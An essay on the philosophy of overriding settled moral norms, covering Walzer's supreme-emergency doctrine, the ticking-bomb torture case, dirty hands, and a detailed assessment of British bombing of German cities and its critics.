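# Supreme emergency and ticking-bomb arguments for overriding settled norms

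## What do supreme-emergency and ticking-bomb arguments claim?

The American political philosopher Michael Walzer used the term "supreme emergency" in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) for a danger that is both imminent and of an unusual, horrifying kind. He argued that a country in such danger may deliberately attack civilians if nothing else will save it, overriding noncombatant immunity, the rule that armies may not target civilians. His leading example was Britain in 1940, which had few means of striking at Nazi Germany except bombing its cities. Lund (2011) defends the doctrine in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”* and stresses that it applies only when the country is fighting a just war, the attacks are necessary, and the defeat they avert would be both imminent and morally disastrous, which losing a province or accepting a humiliating peace would not be.

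In the ticking-bomb case, a hypothetical about torture, officials hold a captive who knows where a bomb is hidden in a city. The bomb will go off within hours, and only torture will get the location out of him in time. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, the bomb is nuclear, the person facing torture is innocent, and the lives at stake number ten, a thousand, or a million. Many people think that forbidding torture even to save a million lives would refute a moral theory. *Torture & Ticking Bombs* (Hall 2023) reports that prominent British politicians have appealed to the case in evidence to a parliamentary committee.

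### The shared form

One case is about bomber crews and the other about an interrogator, but the reasoning is the same:

1. A settled norm forbids the act.
2. A threat is grave and near.
3. The act would avert the threat.
4. Nothing else would avert it.
5. So the act is permissible, this once.

A settled norm is a moral or legal limit that people and institutions normally follow without reconsidering it each time. Premises 3 and 4 are easy to confuse, but they are distinct because an act can work when something milder would have worked too, and it can fail even when it is the only option left.

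The conclusion is narrow because it leaves the norm in force on every other occasion. In *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, Waldron (2020) similarly reads Walzer as working out what happens when the stakes have risen so high that the conditions that make restraint workable have failed, rather than as proposing an amendment to the laws of war.

The argument form also does not specify the act. Hall objects that the ticking-bomb argument, if sound, shows that leaders should sometimes break a grave moral rule to stop a disaster, but gives no reason to think that torture would stop one. Premise 3 therefore needs separate evidence for any proposed act.

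### Who needs an exception

The argument matters only to people who accept the norm in premise 1 and might still accept the conclusion. That leaves out two groups.

Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best results. If bombing a city would have the best results, a consequentialist should approve of it whether or not there is an emergency. Some consequentialists keep rules as summaries of what has usually turned out best, but on their view a person who breaks such a rule after careful calculation is using the same method that produced the rule.

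Absolutists hold that some prohibitions bind whatever the consequences, so they can grant all four premises and deny the conclusion. McNaughton and Rawling (2011) point out in *Deontological ethics* that Roman Catholic moral theology has traditionally held this view about intentionally killing the innocent. Immanuel Kant endorsed the Latin maxim "do justice though the world perish".

Threshold deontology lies between the two. Deontology is the view that certain acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm. Threshold deontologists accept this only until the harm of keeping the prohibition passes some very high level, above which consequences determine whether the act is permissible. If that level lies somewhere between two lives and a thousand, an official may not torture one person to save two others but may do so to save a thousand.

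The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a fixed version, in which the threshold *T* stays the same however serious the duty, from a sliding one, in which *T* rises with the wrongness of the act. On the sliding version, it takes much less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby. There is no agreed way to determine where *T* lies, and critics consider this a serious objection to the view. It is also unclear whether, above *T*, one should count lives in the ordinary consequentialist way or continue to give extra weight to the harm one does oneself.

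### Justification, excuse and dirty hands

People who accept the conclusion that the act is "permissible" may disagree about whether it is justified or only excused. A justified act is permissible, so the agent has nothing to answer for, while an excused act is wrong, but the agent deserves less blame or none. A hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard has a justification. A conscript who helps to beat a prisoner because his commander threatens to shoot him has, at most, an excuse. The difference matters in practice because officials can plan and train for an act they believe is justified, while it makes little sense to train people for acts that are wrong but forgivable.

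Walzer had already tried to hold on to both ideas in an essay that *50 Years of Dirty Hands* (Nick and de Wijze, 2023) treats as the start of the modern literature. In his example, a politician wins office on a promise to end a long colonial war. He flies to the colonial capital to negotiate and finds it in the middle of a terrorist campaign. Officials ask him to authorise the torture of a captured rebel leader who knows, or probably knows, where to find bombs that are set to explode in apartment buildings within twenty-four hours. He gives the order, although he has often and angrily condemned torture and believes it is always wrong.

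Walzer (1973) argues in *Political Action* that the politician did what he ought to have done and also committed a moral crime. He is guilty, and his willingness to admit it is the only evidence he can offer that he is a good man. The captive does not deserve torture, even if he approved of the bombing and deserves punishment. Walzer uses the term "dirty hands", from the title of a play by Jean-Paul Sartre, for doing what is right on balance while still committing a wrong.

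The obvious objection is that nobody can do wrong by doing right. Walzer considers three utilitarian versions of it. In the first, each decision is judged separately, so there is no rule to break. He answers that people share rules and have to explain themselves to one another when they break them. In the second, the rules are only guidelines, and a person who departs from one for good reason may be proud of it. Walzer answers that people who break serious rules rarely sound proud. Their pleas often mix justification with excuse, as in Hamlet's "I must be cruel only to be kind", which both claims a good purpose and admits the cruelty. In the third, guilt is useful because it makes people hesitate before they break a rule. Walzer replies that anyone who came to believe guilt was only useful would stop feeling it, and it would then no longer be useful.

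The third reply is clever, and it gives a reason to doubt that utilitarians can explain guilt away without weakening it. But it does not establish that the politician *deserves* to feel guilty, as Walzer needs it to, and for that he relies mostly on how decent people talk and react. The essay offers little to persuade readers who do not share that reaction, though it gives those who do a clear account of overriding a rule, in which the rule still stands and the person who broke it owes something.

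Walzer is less sure what that something is. He distrusts the leader who suffers privately for his decisions, since such a man decides for himself how much he should suffer. He prefers a model from Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, whose revolutionaries kill and then accept execution, and he compares it with civil disobedience, in which protesters break the law and accept the penalty. But while states punish protesters, almost nobody punishes a head of government who breaks a moral rule for reasons of state. This worries Walzer because leaders can never be certain they have found the best way to get the result they want, and they will break a rule too quickly and too often if they aren't punished for it.

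Walzer's 1973 essay allows moral constraints to be overridden in situations far less serious than a supreme emergency. Its other example is a candidate who promises school-building contracts to a crooked ward boss in order to win an election. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* explains that Walzer later allowed deep moral constraints to be overridden only in conditions close to catastrophe. A worthwhile election, or even several bombs in one city, would fall well short of that standard.

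### Where the two phrases come from

The torture scenario is much older than Walzer's essay. *The Fire-Raisers* (Davies, 2012) dates the writings on torture by Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, to the late 1770s, when he wrote two manuscripts, and the spring of 1804, when he was working on the law of evidence. The 1804 fragment has most of the elements of the modern scenario: a single man under interrogation, a hundred innocent people whom others will otherwise torture, no time for ordinary legal procedure, and a way to check the answer. It does not pose a dilemma, since a utilitarian has no absolute rule to override; Walzer added that rule. His essay does not use the word "ticking", but its bombs are due to explode within a day.

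"Supreme emergency" is Winston Churchill's phrase, though accounts differ on when he first used it. Many point to his first broadcast as prime minister, which the International Churchill Society (1940) dates to 19 May 1940. Teaching American History's text of the speech, *Be Ye Men of Valour*, has the phrase in a passage about the coming battle for Britain, where Churchill warns his own people that the government will make drastic demands on their property and working hours.

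Churchill had used the words "supreme emergency" five months earlier, in a memorandum of 16 December 1939. As the minister in charge of the navy, he was urging the cabinet to mine neutral Norway's waters to cut off Germany's winter supply of iron ore. The memorandum appears in his memoir *The Gathering Storm*, in the edition put online by Distributed Proofreaders Canada (2019). A parliamentary question in Hansard (1949) gives the same date, but the questioner was citing the memoir, so this is not independent confirmation. Unless an earlier use turns up, 1939 is the better date for the phrase.

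The memorandum is also much closer to what is now called the supreme-emergency argument. Churchill wrote that Britain was fighting to restore the rule of law and so had a right "to abrogate for a space" some of that law's conventions. He argued that it would be irrational to let an aggressor benefit first from breaking the law and then from its opponents' respect for it. However, he wanted to infringe a neutral country's rights, not to kill civilians, and he expected any breach to be free of "inhumanity of any kind". The cabinet discussed the plan on 22 December and gave no order to carry it out.

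### Six tests

The six tests below are this reference's summary of conditions that recur in writing on these cases, and no single author sets them out as a list. Gravity, imminence and necessity appear in Lund's statement of Walzer's doctrine. The other three are prominent in the philosopher Henry Shue's criticism of the ticking-bomb case. In Hall's summary of that criticism, the stock case assumes that the officials have the right captive, that torture will promptly produce a true answer, and that torture will remain rare.

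1. Gravity is how bad the harm would be if nobody broke the norm. A dam about to burst above a city is grave in a way that a flooded cellar is not.
2. Probability is how likely the harm is, given what the decision-maker actually knows. Police who watched a man plant a bomb know far more than police who found his name in a suspect's phone.
3. Imminence is how soon the harm will arrive, and so whether slower remedies still have time to work. A bomb set for noon today leaves no time for a long investigation; a plot to build one next year does.
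4. Necessity is whether the forbidden act is the only way to avert the harm. If the police can empty the building, they do not need to torture anyone to save the people inside.
5. Effectiveness is whether the forbidden act would in fact avert the harm. A captive who gives a false address to stop the pain has saved nobody.
6. Containment is whether the exception can be kept from spreading to other cases. A government that still collects a wartime tax decades after the peace has failed this test.

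Churchill's Norwegian plan meets some of the tests better than others. It does well on gravity, since he expected defeat to bring "an age of barbaric violence" and to end the independence of every small country in Europe. It does badly on imminence, because he was writing about shortages that would be felt by the following May. On necessity, he claimed only that no other measure open to Britain for many months offered so good a chance, but the best available measure need not be the only one. Effectiveness depended on stopping ore from three ports, and the minefields he proposed off Norway dealt with only one of them. On containment, he asked for a few small minefields but suggested in the same paper that Britain could occupy Narvik and Bergen if Germany retaliated. A threshold deontologist with a sliding threshold might still approve, because mining a neutral's waters is a far smaller wrong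 than bombing a city and needs less to outweigh it.

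## Did the danger of 1940 justify bombing German cities?

Walzer holds that the danger justified bombing German cities from the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942, but not the heavier raids of the nearly three years that followed. Philosophers dispute whether any danger could justify killing civilians on purpose. Even if one accepts Walzer's conditions, the evidence that Britain met them during the early raids is weaker than his verdict suggests.

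### Walzer's two criteria

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer (1977) requires the danger to be both imminent and horrifying. A country facing a horrifying but distant danger still has time to fight by lawful means, and one facing a close but ordinary danger does not stand to lose enough to justify killing civilians.

Walzer thinks people at war tend to argue only from how close the danger is, because they can rarely agree on how bad it is. His example is Stanley Baldwin, three times British prime minister, who doubted in 1932 that any treaty against bombing would hold in wartime. Baldwin argued that a man with his back to the wall, about to be killed, will use whatever weapon he has. Walzer replies that people do not always behave like this, and that we often think they have a duty to risk death rather than attack the innocent. A country losing a war is also not always like a man about to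 be killed, since many defeats do not threaten a country's survival. Walzer is just as sceptical of Churchill's phrase "supreme emergency" in 1939, which he calls "rhetorical heightening".

Walzer thinks Nazism meets the criterion of horror because the results of a Nazi victory would have been "immeasurably awful". He admits that he is assuming this, and he points to the experience of Nazi rule instead of arguing for it. Few readers will object, but he also places Nazism at the outer limit of what people have had to fear, so the example does little to show how much less terrible an enemy could be and still meet the criterion.

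The Nazis threatened many countries at once, but Walzer thinks, "though not without hesitation and worry", that a threat to enslave or exterminate a single nation would also be a supreme emergency. He has trouble explaining why, because he doesn't think a person may kill innocent bystanders to save his own life. He rejects the explanation that a nation contains more people than its bombers would kill, because large nations would then have more rights in an emergency than small ones. He instead argues that we can live in a world where individuals are sometimes murdered, but that a world where whole peoples are massacred or enslaved is unbearable. For him, the highest values of international society are the survival and freedom of political communities, whose members inherit a way of life and pass it on to their children.

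Walzer relies on this idea more heavily in a later essay, "Emergency Ethics". Sandin (2008), in *Supreme Emergencies Without the Bad Guys*, compares the earlier definition of a supreme emergency with the later one, under which it exists "when our deepest values and our collective survival are in imminent danger". Walzer calls the doctrine communitarian, meaning that the end of a community is a greater loss than the sum of its members' deaths, since a way of life ends with them. He allows leaders in such an emergency to do whatever is militarily necessary unless this would cause an even worse disaster, and the only one he mentions is the destruction of humanity. Sandin doubts that leaders could tell whether they were within this limit, because emergencies are usually rushed and chaotic.

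The new definition focuses less on the enemy's character and more on what the community could lose. The change makes no difference for Britain in 1940, but it might in other cases. Sandin argues that a version of the doctrine could cover a threat with no enemy, such as a pandemic.

### What the bombers did, and when

Walzer holds that the two criteria were first met together after the defeat of France in June 1940. A directive that month required the crews of Bomber Command, the part of the Royal Air Force (RAF) that flew the long-range raids, to identify particular targets and aim at them, and forbade indiscriminate bombing. In November, after the German air force raided Coventry, the crews' new instructions were simply to aim at the centre of a city.

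The change had a technical reason. British bombers could fly effectively only at night, and with the navigational equipment they carried, crews could not reasonably aim at anything smaller than a fairly large city. The Butt report of August 1941 measured the problem. In Walzer's summary, about two-thirds of the aircraft sent out attacked their target, and only a third of those dropped their bombs within five miles of the aiming point, or about two in every nine aircraft sent. A circle with a five-mile radius covers almost eighty square miles, so even these crews may have hit nothing of military value.

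The government chose targets the bombers were more likely to hit, though it could have concluded that the bombers were not worth using. Under the area-bombing directive of February 1942, crews were to aim at built-up areas rather than dockyards or aircraft factories, with the stated purpose of destroying civilian morale. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, calculated that bombing could make a third of the German population homeless by 1943, and working-class districts became the main targets. A group of scientists sharply attacked his calculations.

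The most destructive raids came later. Bomber Command burned much of Hamburg in the summer of 1943, and in February 1945, with the war nearly won, British and American aircraft destroyed the centre of Dresden. Walzer put the number of dead at Dresden at about 100,000, but later estimates are far lower. He writes that the British campaign as a whole killed about 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians, and seriously injured 780,000. The great majority of these civilians died after the date when he thinks the emergency ended.

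When Britain was in most danger, its bombers could do little to reduce it. By the time they could destroy a city in a night, Germany was losing. Navigation had also improved enough for crews to hit specific military targets, which weakened the original technical reason for aiming at whole cities. At times these targets took priority, as they did before the invasion of France in June 1944.

### Was the early bombing necessary?

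Walzer defends the early raids with what he calls a "morally important fantasy". He imagines himself in power, deciding whether to bomb cities. He supposes that this is the only systematic and effective use of the bombers, and that without it the chance of ever defeating Germany would fall drastically. He must then wager a definite crime, the killing of innocent people, against the immeasurable evil of a Nazi victory.

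He declines to put numbers on the chances, but he argues that the more certain a German victory would be without the bombing, the easier the bombing is to justify. A reasonable chance of winning some other way would rule it out. Someone who has studied the case, taken the best advice and looked for alternatives must make the wager, provided their fear is neither hysterical nor self-serving. They could still be wrong, because Britain could win the war and historians could later show that the killing had contributed nothing.

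Walzer thinks the victims' nationality should not make the wager easier. Allied crews killed many French civilians while aiming at military targets in occupied France, but most people on the Allied side would have found deliberately bombing French residential districts much harder to accept than bombing German ones. Yet German civilians had the same right not to be murdered, and even if some of them shared responsibility for Nazism, a bomber crew could not pick them out.

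The defence holds that the bombing was justified if it alone preserved a reasonable chance of victory. Whether it did, or whether British leaders had good reason to think so, is a historical question.

The best argument for the early raids is that Britain had no other way to attack Germany. Arthur Harris, who led Bomber Command from early 1942, wrote that it was the only force in the West that could take offensive action against Germany. Churchill had gone further in September 1940, saying that the bombers alone provided "the means of victory". Walzer thinks that nobody had a right to be so certain. Harris's weaker claim is more plausible, since Britain had lost its foothold in France and could not put an army back there soon. His claim also became a somewhat stronger reason for bombing after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, because Britain could now help an ally fighting the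 German army on land by forcing Germany to defend its cities. But if the Soviet Union could hold out, Britain's survival no longer depended on the bombers.

Another argument for the bombing was about morale. Churchill assumed that the British people needed to know that German cities were suffering as theirs had. The opinion polls Walzer cites do not support this very well. In 1941 about three-quarters of people in some rural northern areas that had hardly been bombed wanted reprisal raids, against 45 per cent in central London. Even in 1944 an overwhelming majority believed that the RAF was attacking only military targets. News of the raids pleased people, but if most thought the targets were military, it's hard to argue that their morale depended on killing civilians.

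Another, more speculative argument rests on a scholar's suggestion, mentioned by Walzer, that Churchill bombed Berlin in 1940 to provoke the Germans into attacking London and so draw their bombers away from RAF bases. If that is right, bombing a capital city may have helped Britain survive at the worst moment. But a few raids would have been enough, and crews then still had orders to aim at identified targets, so the argument would not justify years of attacks on residential districts.

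Bellamy, in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, argues that Britain never faced the choice Walzer describes. He points out that Britain was not really alone in 1940, since it had considerable help from Australia, Canada, India and other parts of the Commonwealth, and from partisans in Europe. His main argument is about the RAF. In 1918 Frederick Sykes, the chief of the British air staff, was already recommending bombing densely populated industrial centres to break the workers' morale. Hugh Trenchard, who dominated the RAF between the wars, said that the army's policy was to defeat the enemy army and the air force's was to defeat the enemy nation. Bellamy concludes that by 1940 ministers saw bombing cities as the only alternative to doing nothing, because the air force had spent twenty years preparing to bomb them.

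Bellamy's alternative comes from John Slessor, an RAF officer who lectured at the Army Staff College between 1931 and 1934. Slessor wanted aircraft to attack the enemy's supply lines, communications and headquarters and to support troops on the ground. The American air force used a similar strategy very effectively before the Normandy landings of 1944.

This is good evidence that the RAF's preferences narrowed the choice, but it does not show that Slessor's plan would have worked in the autumn of 1940. He had in mind a land war in Europe with a British army taking part, and the Normandy example also involved an army. After the fall of France there was no such front in western Europe. Bellamy might answer that the RAF could have built different aircraft in the 1930s, and that a country shouldn't be able to justify its actions by a necessity it created by neglecting the alternatives. That is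 a fair criticism of the people who planned the air force, but it is less useful to a prime minister who has to fight with the aircraft he already has.

Bellamy also says the bombing was ineffective, since German production more than tripled between February 1942 and July 1944. That increase cannot settle the matter, because production might have risen faster without the raids, and the period begins after the most dangerous months were over. The Butt report is much better evidence for 1940 and 1941 because it measured what the bombers were doing at the time.

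The more serious weakness in the case for necessity is that bombing cities could have been the only way to attack Germany without being the only way to avoid defeat. Walzer notes that Britain could have postponed its offensive until conditions improved, and that the rules of war would have required this. There was also military pressure to do so. Harris had to resist repeated calls to use his aircraft to support ground forces, and at the height of the German raids on Britain many British officers still thought Britain should attack only military targets. Waiting would have been unacceptable only if it made a German victory much more likely. Walzer supposes that it would have, but he offers little evidence, and a force that got two in nine of its aircraft within five miles of the aiming point is unlikely to have determined whether Germany won.

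Primoratz (2010), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, points out that high political and military committees discussed the bombing of German cities in conditions that allowed rational thought. Its supporters therefore cannot excuse it as an act of panic and have to show that it was justified.

### When the permission ran out

Walzer relies on Churchill to date the end of the emergency. In July 1942 Churchill recalled that when Britain was fighting alone, it had planned to win by shattering Germany with bombs. Since then, he said, the German army's losses to the Russians and the arrival of American troops and weapons had opened other possibilities. Walzer thinks Britain should then have limited its bombers to legitimate military targets. Churchill thought it would be a mistake to give up the original plan, and the raids grew.

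By Walzer's own standard, July 1942 looks too late. He says that a reasonable chance of avoiding the evil in another way rules out the bombing. The Soviet Union had been in the war since June 1941 and the United States since December, and over the winter the Red Army had driven the Germans back from Moscow. Germany could still have won in February 1942, and its armies advanced again that summer, but Britain surely had a reasonable chance of winning without burning cities. If so, the permission had already lapsed when the government issued the area-bombing directive. This is also a problem for Primoratz's account, which places Britain's predicament in early 1942. He agrees with Walzer, though, that the argument cannot justify most of the campaign, because it soon became obvious that Germany would not win.

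After 1942, Harris and others defended the raids on new grounds, claiming that they would end the war sooner and save more lives than they took. Some experts think the war might have ended earlier if the bombers had concentrated on targets such as oil refineries. Walzer argues that even if Harris was right, leaders may not kill hundreds of thousands of innocent people to spare a larger number of others. In his view, only the danger of a catastrophic defeat can override the rights of innocent people, and a slower victory, or one with greater losses, is not a catastrophic defeat. This is why he condemns the destruction of Dresden. Churchill had doubts afterwards, and wrote that it was time to review the bombing of cities "simply for the sake of increasing the terror, though under other pretexts".

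Those doubts came close to the admission that Walzer's idea of dirty hands calls for, but Churchill never said publicly that the bombing had been wrong. Instead the government snubbed the people who had carried it out. Harris did not get the peerage that other well-known commanders received, and he left England for Rhodesia. Walzer sees some value in this because it helped a little to reaffirm the rule that Britain had broken. But he concedes that Harris had a fair complaint. Churchill deserved a full share of the blame, and it would have been better if he had explained to the country the moral wrong done to secure its survival.

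The atomic bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 had a more careful defence. American officials expected over two million Japanese soldiers to resist an invasion. They thought the war might last until late 1946 and bring up to a million more American casualties and much higher Japanese losses. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, argued that nobody in his position could have failed to use a weapon that might save those lives.

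Walzer replies that this is a different argument from the one about Britain. In 1940 the British could argue that unless they bombed cities, the Nazis would win and slaughter their opponents. In 1945 the Americans argued that unless they dropped the atomic bomb, they themselves would invade Japan and go on burning its cities. They were threatening the slaughter that the bomb was supposed to prevent, and they could have avoided it by giving up their demand for unconditional surrender. He thinks Japan's military expansion was more ordinary than Germany's, so the Allies needed to defeat Japan but not to overthrow its government. He calls the bombing a double crime because the United States killed civilians without first trying to negotiate.

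His description of Japan is open to challenge. Fighting continued in China, and any delay would have harmed people there, who had no say in American war aims. But that is a reason to negotiate quickly, and it does not show that negotiation would have failed.

The American philosopher John Rawls also condemned the atomic bombings, and as Bellamy notes, he used the supreme-emergency exception to do it, in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). The exception allows deliberate attacks on civilians only in a supreme emergency, and the United States was not in one in August 1945, when it was about to win the war.

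### The six tests in both periods

The bombing of 1940–41 does better on some of the six tests than the bombing of 1943–45, but neither passes all six.

| Test | 1940–41 | 1943–45 |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | Passes. Defeat would have left most of Europe under Nazi rule. | Passes in part. The war and the Nazi genocide continued, but Germany was losing. |
| Probability | Passes, although nobody could put a reliable number on it. | Fails for defeat. A longer war was certain to cost more lives. |
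| Imminence | Passes, most clearly in the summer of 1940. | Fails for defeat. |
| Necessity | Doubtful. Britain had no other way to attack Germany, but it could defend itself and wait. | Fails. Allied armies were winning, and bombers could hit smaller targets. |
| Effectiveness | Fails on the figures in the Butt report. | Disputed. The raids destroyed cities, but other targets might have ended the war sooner. |
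| Containment | Fails. Orders moved from identified targets to city centres within five months. | Fails. The heaviest raids came after the emergency was over. |

The verdict on the bombing's effectiveness in 1940–41 depends partly on hindsight. Churchill did not have the Butt report in September 1940, and he may have believed that the bombers could win the war. Walzer asks only that a leader take the best advice he can find, so the decision of November 1940 is easier to defend than the one of February 1942. By then the government had known for six months how inaccurate the bombing was.

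The genocide is the hardest consideration for 1943–45. If bombing cities had shortened the war by several months, it might have saved a great many people in Nazi camps and occupied countries. A threshold deontologist who counts lives in the ordinary way once the harm is large enough could take that as a reason to continue, though Walzer would not. But the deontologist would need good evidence that the raids were shortening the war, and doing so more effectively than attacks on oil or transport would have.

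The clearest failure was that the bombing policy was not contained. In 1942 Churchill acknowledged that Britain had other ways to win, but he kept the policy and found a new reason for it. The policy also spread to the American war against Japan. Walzer calls the British campaign the crucial precedent for the fire-bombing of Tokyo, which killed an estimated 100,000 people in March 1945, and then for the atomic bombs.

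## Can any danger be grave enough to permit killing the innocent?

Even if Walzer is wrong about Britain, he may be right that some danger would permit an army to kill civilians on purpose. Some critics say no danger could permit this, while others would keep the exemption but allow it in far fewer cases. The case for keeping it is strongest when a whole people faces extermination, but even then its defenders struggle to explain why this danger is grave enough when slightly smaller ones are not.

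Benbaji (2010), in *Dehumanization, Lesser Evil and the Supreme Emergency Exemption*, imagines a small, decent country that a large, evil state is about to exterminate. No other country is at risk. The small country's leaders can save it only by using weapons of mass destruction, which would kill more innocent people than they would save. Suppose the weapons would kill two million innocent people to save the country's one million inhabitants. Walzer's doctrine seems to permit the attack, since he thinks a threat to exterminate a single nation is grave enough.

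### Why should only states have the exemption?

Walzer treated the exemption as one for the leaders of states. In a separate essay, he argued that terrorism by other groups is never justified, because people in a democracy can pursue their grievances in other ways and terrorism against a totalitarian state is bound to fail. Primoratz points out that the bombing of German cities, the one campaign Walzer defends, was also an attack on civilians in a totalitarian state. Nathanson (2010), in *The supreme emergency exception*, also finds Walzer inconsistent. If terrorism is the indiscriminate killing of civilians for a political goal, as Walzer says, then the British raids before 1942 were terrorism, and he cannot condemn all terrorism while defending them.

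In Primoratz's account, the philosopher C.A.J. Coady asks why only states should have the supreme emergency exemption. Insurgent groups can also act for a political community, such as a people without a state, so the exemption can't be limited to states on the ground that the survival of political communities is one of the highest values of international society. Coady then asks why it shouldn't extend to a huge corporation, since many people's livelihoods may depend on it, or to an individual, who can be as desperate as a country. But if all of them can use the exemption, it loses the "rarity value" that gives it much of its plausibility. Coady concludes that nobody should have it.

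When Walzer reprinted his essay on terrorism, he conceded that a non-state group might be justified in using terrorism in a supreme emergency, but only if it faced genocide, and he added that no recent terrorist campaign had met this condition. Schwenkenbecher (2009), in *Terrorism, Supreme Emergency and Killing the Innocent*, also argues that the exemption can justify terrorism against innocent people. Primoratz accepts that a stateless people has the same claim as a state, but he thinks corporations and individuals do not. A people, unlike a company, provides the framework for its members' whole lives and connects them with a shared past and future.

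This is a good answer to Coady, because few groups face genocide and the exemption stays rare even if stateless peoples can use it. A practical difficulty is that several insurgent groups may claim to speak for the same people, and the most violent of them may be the first to declare a supreme emergency.

### Would every country at war claim it?

Primoratz summarises another criticism from Nathanson, who finds two definitions of a supreme emergency in Walzer. One is a threat to civilised values, or to "everything decent in our lives", which Nathanson thinks covers far too much. Many Americans felt they faced such a threat after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Osama bin Laden's supporters probably saw the United States as one. An article in Dissent reports that Coady also finds the idea "too elastic", because it depends so much on subjective views of what counts as an emergency.

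The other definition is a threat to enslave or exterminate a nation. This is much clearer, but Nathanson argues that Britain did not face such a threat. He also expects people who face lesser disasters to reject a standard that excludes them. People might abuse even a strict standard. Bellamy's example is that Serbs in the 1990s could have argued that defeat in Bosnia and Kosovo would lead to their own massacre and expulsion. He doesn't find the argument plausible, but he thinks Walzer's doctrine allows them to make it.

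Primoratz would keep only the clearer definition, even if that means Britain was not in a supreme emergency. He adds, correctly, that people can misapply any moral rule. But a mistake about this rule does far more harm than most, because a leader who wrongly thinks he is in a supreme emergency may destroy a city.

Bellamy makes four objections to the doctrine itself, the first being that it is inconsistent. Walzer says that civilians have rights that limit what anyone may do for the general good, and then lets the general good override them. Bellamy concludes that the doctrine is utilitarian and the rights are only conditional. Primoratz replies that any sensible theory gives some weight to consequences, and that a utilitarian is someone who considers nothing else. The example of the small country supports his reply, because a simple utilitarian would forbid its leaders to kill two million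 people to save one million. Lund also defends Walzer's consistency. He calls the doctrine "tightly cabined", meaning confined within narrow limits, and thinks it fits Walzer's pluralism about the foundations of ethics, the value he places on political community, and his doubts that abstract philosophy can settle urgent political questions.

Bellamy next objects that an exception weakens the rule. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 require humane treatment "in all circumstances" for people who take no part in the fighting. When Bellamy wrote in 2004, the leaders of almost a hundred states would have faced criminal charges under the statute of the International Criminal Court if they ordered attacks on civilians. None of the legal or ethical sources he cites makes the protection depend on military necessity. On Waldron's reading, though, Walzer is not asking anyone to change the law, so the lack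 of a legal exception for emergencies does not refute him. Even so, a leader who has read Walzer may be more willing to break the law.

Bellamy also argues that no country has to choose between killing civilians and losing, as he thinks Britain did not, because armed forces that refuse to attack civilians develop other ways to fight. This argument is little help to leaders who have no time to develop them, as in 1940.

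Bellamy's last objection is that killing civilians is bad strategy. Bombs dropped on a city can't be used against the enemy's army, and a country in extreme danger has none to spare. He argues that Britain survived in 1940–41 because the German air force failed to win control of the skies, and that the bombing of German cities played no part. He finds it hard to recall any war won by killing noncombatants. Some people would name the war against Japan, though historians still disagree about why Japan surrendered. Even if Bellamy is right, he has shown only that leaders never meet Walzer's condition of necessity, which leaves open whether attacking civilians would be wrong if they did meet it.

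### Is killing as a side effect any different?

Bellamy argues that countries in a supreme emergency should rely on the doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes harm that people intend from harm they only foresee. It permits an attack that will kill civilians if the goal is good, the attackers do not intend the deaths, the deaths are not the means to the goal, and the good outweighs the harm. Bellamy would still forbid killing civilians intentionally in a supreme emergency, but he would allow pilots to fly higher for their own safety, even though more of their bombs would then hit civilians. He would also allow soldiers to fire without first making sure that no civilians were present, and perhaps to use small nuclear weapons where enemy troops are concentrated.

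Neu (2014), in *The supreme emergency of war*, argues that leaders already face a supreme emergency whenever they have moral reasons to do something that they know will kill innocent people, whether or not they intend the deaths. Neu takes no position on whether war can be justified, but argues that if supreme emergencies exist, every situation in which a country could justifiably wage war is one.

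A defender of double effect can reply that the two kinds of attacker have different aims. A crew bombing an arms factory would be glad to hear that everyone nearby had left, but a crew trying to terrorise the residents would fail if they had gone. Walzer also expects soldiers to accept some risk to themselves to save civilians. These points help to explain why intended killing is worse than foreseen killing, but Neu's argument requires only that foreseen killing is also wrong enough to leave those who do it with dirty hands.

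The argument is especially awkward for Bellamy, who would permit "almost any degree of collateral damage" in an emergency if the military targets were important enough. If the small country could save itself by bombing barracks in the large state's cities with ordinary explosives, his principle might permit the raids even if they killed hundreds of thousands of civilians, yet forbid a deliberate attack on civilians in a single street. He thinks fewer civilians would probably die under his rule, but admits he cannot prove it.

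### What may the small country do?

Primoratz would permit the attack only on very strong evidence. He replaces "supreme emergency" with "moral disaster", which he limits to the extermination of a people or its expulsion from its land. He rejects Walzer's talk of a threat to morality itself because even in the Nazi and Soviet camps, prisoners and guards went on thinking and acting morally. He excludes the loss of political independence because some states do not deserve to survive, and even the people of a good state can lose their political independence without losing everything decent in their lives. He also excludes enslavement because an enslaved people can still hope for freedom.

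He also rejects Walzer's wager, which he thinks gives too little weight to the people the leaders would kill. He requires very strong reasons to believe that attacking civilians will work and that nothing else will.

Primoratz's reason for excluding enslavement seems to exclude expulsion too, because an expelled people can hope to return. His narrower list also would not have stopped Serbs from citing their fear of expulsion. His demand for evidence would probably do more than the list to keep the exemption rare, since leaders at war seldom have good reason to be sure that one terrible act will save their country.

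The philosopher Brian Orend thinks the small country's leaders will do wrong whatever they choose, which he calls a moral tragedy. If they attack, they murder civilians, and if they don't, they fail to protect their own people from murder. He expects them to fight for survival and thinks we may excuse them, as we might excuse a terrified man who escapes a murderer by using a bystander as a shield. His view avoids Walzer's paradox because it holds that nobody is ever right to do wrong. But it depends on a kind of terror that rarely drives governments, as the British committees show. Sandin adds that individuals have instincts and countries do not, and that a frightened individual may simply flee.

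Orend also says that countries in this position should act only as a last resort, announce what they intend to do, appeal to other countries for help, aim only at survival, and have a reasonable chance of success. He presents these five rules as advice about survival, but Sandin argues that most of them are really moral rules. Announcing an attack could ruin it, which would not help the country survive. A country that will otherwise perish has a selfish reason to try even something that will probably fail, so requiring a reasonable chance of success makes sense mainly as a protection for the victims. The rules also conflict with Orend's excuse, because leaders who work through a checklist are not acting from animal terror. Parkin applies the idea of tragedy to war more generally, holding that neither waging war to prevent a great disaster nor failing to prevent it can be justified.

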